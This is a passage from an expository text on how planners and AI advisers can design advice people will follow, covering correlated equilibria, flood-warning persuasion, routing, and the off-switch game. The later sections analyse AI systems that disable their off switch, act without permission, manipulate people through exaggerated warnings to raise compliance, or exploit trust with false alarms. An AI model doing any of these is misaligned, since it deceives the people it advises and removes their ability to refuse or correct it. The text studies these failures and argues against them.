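The previous section described how to protect plans against people who ignore advice at the worst possible moments. Most people aren't trying to do damage, but they follow advice only when it benefits them. A planner that has information about their interests can often predict what they will do, and can look for a plan that they have their own reasons to follow.

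### Obedience constraints

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, imagines a trusted mediator. Everyone privately tells the mediator what they know, and the mediator privately recommends an action to each of them. Anyone can lie or disobey. A plan is incentive compatible if each person does best by being honest and obedient when everyone else is. The obedience constraint is the part of this condition that requires following the recommendation to be in the person's own interest, given what the recommendation reveals.

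Suppose two neighbouring towns must each decide whether to close their markets during an outbreak. The table lists town A's payoff first, then town B's.

| | B closes | B stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A closes | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A stays open | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Telling both towns to close would give the best total if both obeyed. But if A expects B to obey, A gains by staying open, because it gets 7 instead of 6. B can reason the same way, so towns that understand the plan may both stay open and get nothing.

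The adviser can do better by keeping each town unsure what the other was told. Suppose it picks one of three plans with equal probability: both close, only A closes, or only B closes. A town told to close knows that the other is equally likely to close or stay open. Obeying gives it (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and staying open gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A town told to stay open knows that the other will close, so it also does better by obeying. Each town gets 5 on average, more than the 4.67 each gets if both choose at random with probabilities that give neither a reason to change. Private recommendations that everyone is willing to follow form a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

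A Bayes correlated equilibrium extends this to an adviser who also knows something that the people don't, such as whether a flood is coming. Let P(ω) be the probability of situation ω, and σ(a | ω) the probability that the adviser recommends the combination of actions a in that situation. For every person i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ, the plan must satisfy

Σ P(ω) · σ(a | ω) · [uᵢ(a, ω) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, ω)] ≥ 0

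The sum runs over the situations and over a₋ᵢ, the recommendations to everyone else. The bracket is what person i gains by obeying instead of switching to a′ᵢ. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that a planner can find the best obedient plan by linear programming, because the probabilities σ enter only as multipliers. Computers can solve such problems quickly unless the number of combinations is enormous.

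The formula assumes that the adviser already knows ω. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) points out that Myerson's mediator has to ask people for it, so the mediator also needs them to be honest. The adviser must also know what people want. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies platforms that have to learn this from what people do.

Even when a plan meets every constraint, obeying may not be the only sensible response. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes games in which one person always does best by obeying and the other wants to obey only if the first does. If neither knows which role she has, both may obey, or both may disobey because each expects the other to. Telling them their roles prevents both from disobeying, because the first person will obey whatever happens and the other will follow. Whitmeyer proves that, when people lack information,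 recommending actions is always sufficient only if the adviser assumes that people will settle on the outcome it likes best. A cautious planner should therefore sometimes explain the situation as well as say what to do.

### Do people follow advice that suits them?

Laboratory experiments with games like the one between the two towns broadly support the theory. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) found that people followed private recommendations only if these formed a correlated equilibrium and paid more than people could expect to earn without advice.

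People also need to believe that others will obey. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, participants were reluctant to follow some recommendations when they played against other people, but followed them against robots that always obeyed, even when another person received the robot's earnings. This suggests that they were reluctant because they doubted what the other player would do, not because they were concerned for that player. A city might get more compliance by publishing how many residents are following its advice, if the number is high.

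When people don't understand the plan, they may follow advice that violates the constraint. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, had 129 people, in groups of three, play the owners of competing firms. Over 25 rounds, each chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total production rose. If all three pursue their own profit, each firm should produce 24.75 units. If they all cut production to 16.5 units, each firm's profit rises from about 613 to 817, but a firm that then switched to 33 units on its own would make 1,089.

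One group received an algorithm's estimate of their most profitable production level, secretly lowered by 8.25 units. By the last round, they were producing about 6.1 units less than people with no advice and 3.4 less than people who received the unaltered estimate. They also earned more than people with no advice. They complied only partly, since they didn't cut production all the way to 16.5 units and the difference between their choices and the advice didn't shrink over time. In a real market, their lower production would have raised prices for customers, so people's willingness to follow a plan isn't evidence that the plan is good for anyone else.

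### A flood warning

The information a planner holds can be enough to make people comply. The standard model is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) gives a version whose numbers also fit an evacuation.

Suppose a river floods after 30% of heavy storms. Residents leave only if they think a flood is at least 50% likely, so without advice they stay. The adviser knows in advance whether the river will flood, and the residents know how the adviser decides when to issue a warning. If the adviser warns them only before floods, they leave in 30% of heavy storms.

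It can make residents leave more often by also issuing a warning in 3/7 of the safe cases. Warnings then follow 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of storms, and half of the warnings are correct. Residents who hear one think a flood is exactly 50% likely, so they are just willing to leave. Any more false alarms would make them ignore every warning.

If the adviser wants a warning to leave residents at least 60% sure that a flood is coming, it can warn them after at most 2/7 of the storms that don't cause a flood. In general, if a warning has to convince residents that the probability of a flood is at least b, the adviser can issue one after at most a fraction 0.3/b of all storms.

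| Chance of a flood after a warning | Safe cases with a warning | Residents leave, per 100 storms | Needless departures | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3/7 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 2/7 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 75% | 1/7 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 100% | None | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Residents who never left would also be right in 70 of 100 storms. The adviser that gets the most departures is therefore no help to residents by their own standard, which treats a needless departure and a missed flood as equally bad. Residents leave before every flood in every row, so an adviser that optimizes only for their safety gains nothing by adding false alarms. An adviser whose developers rewarded it for the number of people who leave would choose the top row.

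Real forecasters face a harder choice because they don't know whether the river will flood. Suppose that, out of 100 storms, the forecast risk is 80% for 30 of them, 25% for 20 and 2% for 50. If the adviser publishes these figures, residents leave only for the first group and are at home for six of the 30 floods. If it issues the same warning for the first two groups, 58% of warnings are correct, so residents leave for both groups and are at home for only one flood. This adds 15 needless departures. It also means withholding a figure that would have led residents to stay, which is hard to defend unless staying puts other people, such as rescuers, at risk.

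Requiring at least a 60% chance of a flood after a warning would rule out this plan. The adviser could warn residents about only 17 of the 20 medium-risk storms, so residents would miss slightly more floods. A margin for error can therefore reduce false alarms but increase missed floods when forecasts are imperfect.

### Leaving a margin for error

The plan that gets the most residents to leave depends on them sharing the adviser's exact estimate of the risk. If they think the river floods after 29% of storms instead of 30%, a warning raises their estimate to only 48.8%, and nobody leaves. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives a similar example of a seller of apples, who loses every sale if buyers think 32% of the apples are good instead of a third.

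The 60% plan is much sturdier. Residents still leave after a warning even if they think only 23% of storms cause floods. Chen and Lin allow people to choose any action whose expected payoff is within a tolerance γ of the best one. If a right decision is worth 1, a resident who is 60% sure of a flood expects 0.6 from leaving and 0.4 from staying, so the plan works for any γ below 0.2.

Chen and Lin prove that an adviser can usually protect itself in this way with little loss. They assume that each action is the single best choice in some situation. Evacuation meets this condition, because leaving is best if a flood is coming and staying is best otherwise. But an infected resident with no symptoms may lose nothing by going out, whatever her test result. No information can then give her a definite reason to isolate, so the city has to change her incentives or appeal to her concern for others.

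A small margin isn't always best. Yang and Zhang found cases with only two actions and three situations where plain recommendations achieve at most half of what richer messages can. They also showed that finding the best messages exactly is intractable in general, but feasible when there are few actions or few possible situations.

Residents may also learn from past warnings instead of calculating probabilities. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, measure how well people learn by their regret, which is how much better they would have done with the best fixed response to each message. If regret averages δ per round, an adviser with a fixed policy can get within about √δ of its best result with perfectly rational people. The adviser's loss can be much larger than δ because people with an average regret of 0.01 may make choices that are 0.1 worse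 a tenth of the time.

An adviser that changes its policy over time can sometimes exploit people who judge it by its average record, for instance by building trust with a year of accurate warnings and then issuing many false ones. Lin and Chen show that the adviser gains little from this if people learn well enough that they couldn't have done better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. This would be a poor policy for a city anyway, since residents would eventually stop listening.

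### Controlling a share of the traffic

Some good plans can't satisfy the obedience constraints with information alone. The economist Arthur Pigou described an example in 1920. Two roads join the same two towns. The slow road always takes an hour, and the fast road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. The fast road never takes longer than the slow one, so everyone uses it and the journey takes an hour. If half the drivers took the slow road, the average journey would fall to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 hours.

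Now suppose 25% of drivers obey an adviser that sends them to the slow road. The average travel time falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8125 hours, a drop that is three quarters of the possible gain. But the obedient drivers still travel for an hour, while the others now take 45 minutes, so each obedient driver could save 15 minutes by switching. If half of them switch, the average rises to 0.89 hours, and if they all do, it returns to 1 hour.

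Unequal treatment may make obedience fall faster than self-interest alone predicts. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated-equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal studied recommendations that were fair on average but gave one person less each time. They show that people who dislike inequality enough may disobey even when obeying would earn them more money.

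A planner that controls some of the cars, such as a fleet of driverless taxis, can count on those cars to follow the plan. Tim Roughgarden's *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2004) gives guarantees for a planner that controls a share α of the traffic on any number of parallel roads. The planner works out the best overall division of traffic, then sends its own cars to the slowest roads in that division first. The average travel time is then at most 1/α times the best possible. If each road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, the limit drops to 4/(3 + α) times.

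With α = 0.25, these limits are 4 and about 1.23. On Pigou's roads the ratio is 0.8125/0.75, or about 1.08, which is below both. A limit of 4 is still useful because, without any control, the average travel time can be any number of times the best possible, even on two roads. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* shows that the guarantees don't extend to all road networks. They also depend on the planner keeping control, so they don't apply to volunteers who may change their minds.

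An adviser who knows more than drivers do has another option. Suppose roadworks add 0.6 hours to the fast road on half of all days, and drivers can't tell which days. Without advice, 70% of them take the fast road and the average journey takes an hour. Telling everyone about the roadworks doesn't help. All drivers then take the fast road on clear days and 40% take it on days with roadworks, and the journey still takes an hour either way.

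Suppose instead that the adviser privately sends 80% of drivers to the fast road on clear days and 50% on days with roadworks. A driver sent to the slow road knows there is a 5/7 chance of roadworks. If she disobeyed, the fast road would take her 1.01 hours on average, so she obeys. Drivers sent to the fast road also do best by obeying, and the average trip across all drivers falls to 0.945 hours.

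If everyone complied, the best plan would send only 50% of drivers to the fast road on one kind of day and 20% on the other, for an average travel time of 0.855 hours. But a driver told to take the slow road could then save almost a third of an hour by disobeying. The plan that drivers have no reason to disobey achieves less than half of the possible gain.

Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested obedient route advice on 33 students, each of whom made 100 choices. By the end, participants followed it almost all the time. This is weak evidence because Zhu and Savla told participants to follow the advice more often when earlier users had rated it highly. They also paid a bonus for choosing as earlier participants had.

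### When everyone follows the same advice

Universal compliance can be worse than partial compliance if everyone receives the same advice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used two identical roads, each of which takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of commuters on it. If they split equally, everyone travels for 60 minutes. If an app names the road that was quieter yesterday and everyone takes it, they all travel for 100. When a share θ follows the tip and the rest take the other road, the average is

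60 + 160(θ − 0.5)²

The best compliance level is therefore 50%. At 80%, the average is already 74 minutes. An app could avoid this by sending half the drivers to each road, and no driver would then gain by disobeying.

Ezaki and colleagues gave several messages to groups of 50 AI agents, all running the same small GPT-5.4 model, and tested two of the messages on groups of 20 people.

| Daily message | Average minutes, AI agents | Average minutes, people |
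|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Not tested |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 62.0 |
| Tip naming the quieter road | 64 | Not tested |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 | 61.8 |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. Because so many stayed, they gained nothing by ignoring the warning. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but they rarely did, even after 100 rounds.

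People stayed close to an even split, perhaps because they differed in how often they followed the tip. The average was 51% of the time, but some people nearly always followed it and others almost never did. Giving agents different messages also brought them closer to an even split. In groups of 20 agents that saw only yesterday's travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes. Also giving five of the agents the warning cut the average to 65 minutes.

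Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents, all of whom received the tip and the warning.

| AI agents among 20 commuters | People's average minutes | Agents' average minutes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

People gradually moved to the road that the agents avoided. This brought the overall average journey time below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but the agents had longer journeys, as the obedient drivers do on Pigou's roads. If the agents had been choosing routes for customers, those customers would have been worse off for delegating.

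The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, avoided the quieter road even without the warning at its default reasoning setting. All the agents were also told to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another. The agents made choices rather than advising people, so the experiment doesn't show how drivers would respond to an AI adviser. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri cite a study in which drivers followed route advice 40–70% of the time, which would limit the damage from a single shared tip.

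Learning something true can leave people worse off. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) defines the paradox as occurring when some drivers learn about additional roads and their own journeys get longer as a result.

Suppose two routes cross a city. Each has a narrow road, where the travel time in hours equals the share of all drivers using it, and a wide road that always takes an hour. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with it. Drivers split equally between the routes, so everyone takes 1.5 hours. Then an app shows a share m of them a shortcut that links the two narrow roads and takes no time. Those drivers use both narrow roads and take 1 + m hours, while the others take 1.5 + m/2 hours.

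The shortcut saves time for the app's users as long as fewer than half of drivers have the app. Above that share, their journeys take longer than they did before anyone knew about the shortcut, and if everyone has the app, the journey takes two hours. No single driver can gain by ignoring the shortcut, so the obedience constraints hold however many drivers have the app. A planner that checked only whether people were willing to follow its advice would therefore miss these delays.

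Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox can't occur in a network made of sections joined end to end if, within each section, every route has at least one road that no other route uses. Pigou's two roads meet this condition. They also prove that in any other network, some combination of travel times produces the paradox. Better traffic data doesn't necessarily prevent the ordinary version of the paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, still found it in simulations where drivers used information like that from a navigation app.

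### Payments, penalties and exemptions

When information can't give people a reason to comply, the planner can change what they gain or lose. On Pigou's roads, if the toll on the fast road equals the value of half an hour of a driver's time, the two roads are equally attractive when half the drivers use each, and the average journey falls to 0.75 hours. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) treats the same problem for whole networks, where a city sets tolls or a charge for entering an area and drivers then choose their routes.

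Whether drivers benefit from the toll depends on who gets the money. If the city keeps it, drivers on the fast road spend half an hour travelling and pay the equivalent of another half hour, so nobody is better off than before. If the city shares the revenue equally among all drivers, the combined total of time and money falls to the equivalent of 45 minutes for everyone. Paying drivers to use the slow road, with money raised equally from everyone, has the same effect.

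Drivers facing this toll are indifferent between the roads, like the residents who hear the weakest flood warning, but a small error in the toll does little harm. If the toll is worth 0.45 hours instead of 0.5, 45% of drivers take the slow road instead of 50%, and the average travel time rises by less than 1%. When too many drivers choose the fast road, it slows down and some of them switch back to the slow one. An evacuation doesn't correct itself this way, because one resident's departure doesn't give her neighbour a reason to stay.

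A fine deters people only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is worth at least as much as they would gain by breaking the rule. If a driver would save half an hour by switching to the fast road and cameras catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be worth at least five hours to the driver. Penalties also give people a reason to avoid detection. In the contact-tracing simulations, some residents stopped reporting symptoms when isolation rules became stricter.

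Payments can depend on the private recommendation as well as the action. For example, a city could pay residents for staying at home only if it had asked them to. Strausz (2012), in *Mediated contracts and mechanism design*, shows that Myerson's framework already allows such payments and that economists had overlooked their importance.

Exempting the people who would lose most by complying lowers the payment needed to persuade the rest. Suppose a fifth of drivers, such as nurses on their way to a shift, lose three times as much from a delay as everyone else. If the city picks half of all drivers at random for the slow road and offers each the same payment, it has to offer the equivalent of 1.5 hours to persuade the nurses. If it exempts the nurses and picks from the rest, 0.5 hours is enough. Other drivers would then have a reason to pose as nurses, so the exemption should depend on something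 the city can check, such as a hospital rota.

### When a few people act unpredictably

Obedience constraints assume that everyone else will obey, so a plan may fail if a few people misunderstand it or act against their own interests. Kfir Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002) therefore uses a stronger requirement, that following the plan must be each person's best choice even if up to k others do anything at all. Nobody knows who those k people are. Eliaz considers a planner that doesn't know the situation and relies on a group of n people who all do. He proves that the planner can carry out a wide range of decisions correctly as long as k is below n/2 − 1, which means it can tolerate three such people in a group of ten.

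*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), by Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern, distinguishes up to k people who may secretly cooperate to benefit themselves from up to t others who may act unpredictably. In a (k, t)-robust equilibrium, no such coalition can gain by departing from the plan, and the unpredictable people can't harm those who follow it.

A plan can be safe from people who would leave for their own gain and still fail when someone leaves for no reason. In Halpern's bargaining example, each person gets 2 if everyone stays. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. No coalition gains by leaving, but if even one person leaves for no reason, everyone who stays gets nothing. Abraham and colleagues show that, if k + t is less than a third of the group, people can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves.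 This could matter for a city whose residents don't trust the company that runs its AI system.

Making a plan tolerate mistakes can also weaken people's reasons to follow it. Suppose ten neighbours can build a flood wall. Helping costs each of them 1, and a finished wall is worth 5 to each. If the wall needs all ten, each has a reason to help as long as the other nine do, but one person who forgets wastes everyone else's work. If it needs only eight, two people can forget without harm. But then each neighbour who expects the others to turn up would rather stay at home and get 5 than help and get 4.

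The adviser could instead ask exactly eight people, which restores their reason to help but makes the plan fragile again. Or the city could pay slightly more than 1 to everyone who helps. Each neighbour is then better off helping, whatever the others do, and the wall survives two absences. The payments cost the city about 10, compared with a total benefit of 50.

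## Refusals that should change the plan, and pressure to comply

Payments and well-chosen information give people reasons to follow a plan. But sometimes a refusal should change the plan, because the person refusing knows something the AI doesn't. An AI that treats every refusal as an obstacle loses that information. An AI rewarded for results can also have an incentive to pressure people into complying.

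### What an override can reveal

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes the retail experiment mentioned in the first section, in which a seller of replacement car parts let its merchants overrule a data-driven tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overruled it 71.24% of the time. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, raising it for growing products and lowering it for mature and declining ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that merchants do better than the tool when it has little sales history to work from.

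A retailer that looked only at the average might ban overrides and lose the gains they bring on growing products. The override rate alone is even less useful, since merchants who overrule a tool 71% of the time could be mostly right or mostly wrong. It might be better to leave growing products to the merchants and ask them for a reason before they overrule the tool on the rest. These results come from a single retailer, so another company should check the pattern on its own products first.

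Refusals can also reveal a problem before any outcomes are available. Suppose 20% of residents refuse to go to a particular clinic on an ordinary day, but 90% would refuse if it had closed. If the AI initially puts the chance that the clinic has closed at 1%, one refusal raises it to 4%, three in a row to 48%, and four to 81%. This assumes that residents decide independently. If they have all read the same false rumour, four refusals are barely more informative than one. Asking the first resident why she refused would be quicker and more reliable.

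A long history of refusing doesn't prove that someone knows better. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker learns whether a machine was right only when she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy. If she overrules the machine and orders no biopsy, she never finds out, so even a rational person may keep overruling an accurate machine indefinitely.

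### Advice that leaves room for what people know

When people know things that the AI doesn't, the AI can give advice that helps most with the decisions their own knowledge doesn't settle. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm saw only a personality type from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone using only the role, or only the personality type, would at best be right 76% of the time.

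A "predictive" algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of the applicants of that type were good. A "complementary" one applied the same rule but left out engineers, on the assumption that participants would hire them anyway. The two algorithms disagreed only about type E, which reached half only when engineers were counted. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

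| Advice | Correct decisions | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, silent on B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, silent on B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

People followed the complementary advice less often than the predictive advice, yet made better decisions with it. A company that judged the algorithms by compliance would have chosen the worse one. The predictive advice was the best the algorithm could do by itself, so the complementary advice could not have beaten it if participants had always obeyed. The complementary advice did better because participants often ignored it when the applicant was an engineer.

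The experiment was unusually favourable to this approach because McLaughlin and Spiess and the participants all knew exactly how role and personality type determined who was good. Real companies usually have only records of what people decided without advice. For that case, McLaughlin and Spiess derive a cautious rule of learning where people make mistakes and recommending something else there. The rule assumes that people are more likely to comply when they would otherwise have been wrong. The car-parts retailer could apply it by concentrating its advice on mature and declining products.

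### The off-switch game

An AI that wants good outcomes for people can have its own reason to accept a refusal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model an AI that is considering an action worth u to a human, but is unsure what u is. It can act at once, do nothing (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide. A human who knows u and chooses well will allow the action only if u is at least 0. Proposing it is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)] on average, and

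E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side can't be smaller, because max(u, 0) is always at least as large as both u and 0. If the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than acting or doing nothing.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an AI assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she has a 60% chance of approving, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

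An adviser usually can't take the action itself. But an AI that advises residents to isolate could do the equivalent of acting without permission if it overrode a refusal by other means, such as sending alarming messages until the resident gives in. The same argument suggests that the AI should accept her refusal if she knows her own situation and the AI is unsure about it. But the game has only one human, and u is the value to her, so a refusal that is good by that measure may still be bad for neighbours it puts at risk.

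### When deferring doesn't pay

The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether she likes the hotel or not. In the example above, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, which is more than 10 as long as she errs less than 31% of the time. If the assistant is more confident, asking stops being worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

| What the assistant believes the booking is worth | Booking at once | Asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which booking at once is better |
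|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 10 to 70 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

In the last row the assistant is certain that the booking is good, so it gains nothing by asking and loses if there is any chance of a mistaken refusal. If that certainty is misplaced and the true range is −40 to 60, it will book at once and get 10 when it could have got 18 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for several models of imperfect human judgement. In these models, the AI leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

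Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula. If the AI's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[p′(u)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here p(u) is the probability that the human allows an action worth u, and p′(u) is how quickly that probability rises with u. A correction means she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on u. The second is the loss from being overruled by someone whose decisions have nothing to do with u. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

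Making the AI less confident than its evidence justifies would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful, especially when it has many options. Uncertainty also doesn't encourage deference if the AI can get the same information without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might then disable its off switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. An outbreak adviser that can infer residents' circumstances from their phone data has less reason to ask them.

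Neth notes that an AI can value a person's answer without deferring to it. With the −10 to 90 belief and a 2% error rate, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing the answer but staying free to ignore it is worth 40, because the assistant books the hotel whatever she says. Neth argues that overruling people who are probably mistaken is reasonable only if the AI's initial beliefs are reasonable, and the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make the AI safe even if its designers got such details wrong.

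The AI may also know things the user doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of an operating system the code works on, and the user knows which version she has. The payoff is 3 or 5 if the code matches her system, and −1 or −5 if it doesn't. If the assistant always asks permission without telling her which version the code fits, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about code for the newer version and runs the older code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. Even a perfectly rational user therefore does better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

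If the assistant tells her which version the code is for, she can make every decision correctly and the average payoff is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can safely make the decision alone. Passing on only part of it can lead the AI to defer less. It is therefore better for an AI adviser to explain fully before the person decides than to give a bare recommendation and then apply pressure.

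These objections are good reasons not to let an AI adviser calculate, case by case, whether to respect a refusal. A mistaken or overconfident AI would calculate badly, and that is when people most need to be able to refuse. A fixed rule would be safer, under which the AI may ask for a reason and correct a misunderstanding once, but then has to plan around the refusal. If a refusal endangers other people, public health officials can decide whether to require compliance, since they answer to courts and voters.

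### The incentive to raise compliance

An AI can accept every refusal and still influence people beforehand so that they don't refuse. Neth notes that an AI could benefit from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and that being able to switch it off doesn't solve this problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best achievable return never falls as compliance rises. So if a planner can influence compliance and its objective counts only the return, it has a reason to raise compliance by any means the objective doesn't penalise.

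The school example from the first section shows how strong this incentive can be. When the head teacher follows half of the AI's recommendations to take precautions, the return is about 113. Suppose an accurate explanation of the risks would raise her compliance to 60%, and a frightening exaggeration would raise it to 90%. The return would then be about 120 with the accurate explanation and 147 with the exaggeration, so a planner that maximises the return would exaggerate.

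Its designers could subtract a penalty for exaggeration, which in this case would have to be more than about 27. They would also need to detect exaggeration, which is difficult if the AI is better at persuading people than they are at noticing. Or they could remove the incentive by scoring every plan as if compliance were still 50%. Exaggeration would then add nothing to a plan's score, but neither would the accurate explanation or anything else that makes a plan easier to follow. A compromise is to give the planner credit only for increases in compliance that come from approved means, such as sick pay, simpler instructions and checked facts. The city would need to test each approved measure separately to work out why compliance rose.

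There is good evidence that training can make AI more persuasive. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes a December 2025 study in *Science* in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 AI models across three experiments. Models trained to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than models without that training, and certain prompts made models 27% more persuasive. Both had much larger effects than giving the model personal information about the user, which also made little difference in the AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice.

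The researchers also checked the accuracy of nearly half a million claims. Arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, but the more information they contained, the less accurate they tended to be. A model that makes more claims may also make more mistakes, so this doesn't show that people find false claims more convincing than true ones. But it suggests that a developer who trains an adviser only to increase compliance could unintentionally make it less accurate.

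These results concern political opinions, and a resident who agrees that she should isolate may still go to work. The researchers also think there are probably psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, and that long, information-dense conversations are hard to arrange outside an experiment. A health adviser that people consult every day might come closer to those conditions than a political campaign does.

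### Is it honest to adjust advice?

Even without manipulating anyone, a compliance-aware adviser may recommend an action other than the one it thinks is best. In the new-drug example, it recommends the usual drug to a doctor who complies too rarely, although the new drug is better when given at the correct doses. An adviser might also ask for more than it needs, such as ten days of isolation when seven would do, because it expects people to stop early.

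The case for adjusting advice is that people ask for advice to get good results. A doctor who prescribes a slightly weaker pill because her patient forgets to take the stronger one isn't lying to him, and insisting on the ideal treatment would do him no good. Her recommendation is true if it means "this is the best choice for you, given what is likely to happen next".

People may not understand it that way, though. A doctor told to prescribe the usual drug will probably conclude, wrongly, that it is the better drug, and may repeat this to colleagues who would have followed the dosing schedule. The adviser has also judged how reliable she is, and she can't see or dispute that judgement. If it is wrong, her patients miss out on the better treatment and nobody finds out.

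People can also learn to discount requests that ask for too much. Suppose residents isolate for 70% of the time they think is necessary. If seven days are necessary and the city asks for ten, they stay at home for seven. Once they realise the city exaggerates and only seven days are necessary, they stay for about five. To get seven days again, the city would have to ask for just over 14, until residents learn to discount that as well. Meanwhile, residents who comply fully stay at home for twice as long as necessary and may lose a week's pay. If a more dangerous strain later makes 14 days necessary, many people won't believe it.

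An adviser can avoid much of this by disclosing both the ideal action and the reason for its advice. It could tell the doctor that the new drug works slightly better than the usual one if she follows the dosing schedule but much worse if she doesn't, and that it recommends the usual drug because doctors often don't follow the schedule. Disclosure is also a useful test for telling adjustment from manipulation. The city's inflated request for ten days fails this test because it works only while residents don't know why it was inflated.

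Disclosure also changes what people do, for better or worse. In the outbreak example from the first section, an infected resident who ignores the advice infects two others, 1.6 of them in the first five days. Suppose the city says that ten days at home is best, but that the first five prevent most infections. Each person who would have ignored the advice but now isolates for five days prevents 1.6 infections, while each person who cuts their stay from ten days to five causes 0.4. Disclosure therefore reduces infections if fewer than four people cut their stay for each person it persuades to isolate.

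The new drug depends much more on doctors following the dosing schedule. If disclosure leads doctors to try it, patients will be worse off on average unless at least 90% of those doctors follow the schedule, and doctors who overestimate their own reliability could easily push the share below that. The adviser can still be honest by disclosing the reason while keeping the pharmacy checkpoint described earlier.

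McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment gives some evidence that adjusted advice can work when people know about the adjustment. The complementary algorithm recommended rejecting type E applicants even though at least half of them were good, and participants could read an explanation of how it worked while deciding. Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The benefits were clearer among those who got every question right, and mostly too uncertain to detect among the rest. Because everyone with an algorithm received an explanation, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done worse without one. People who understand an algorithm may also be better at the task to begin with.

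### Developers' rules on refusal

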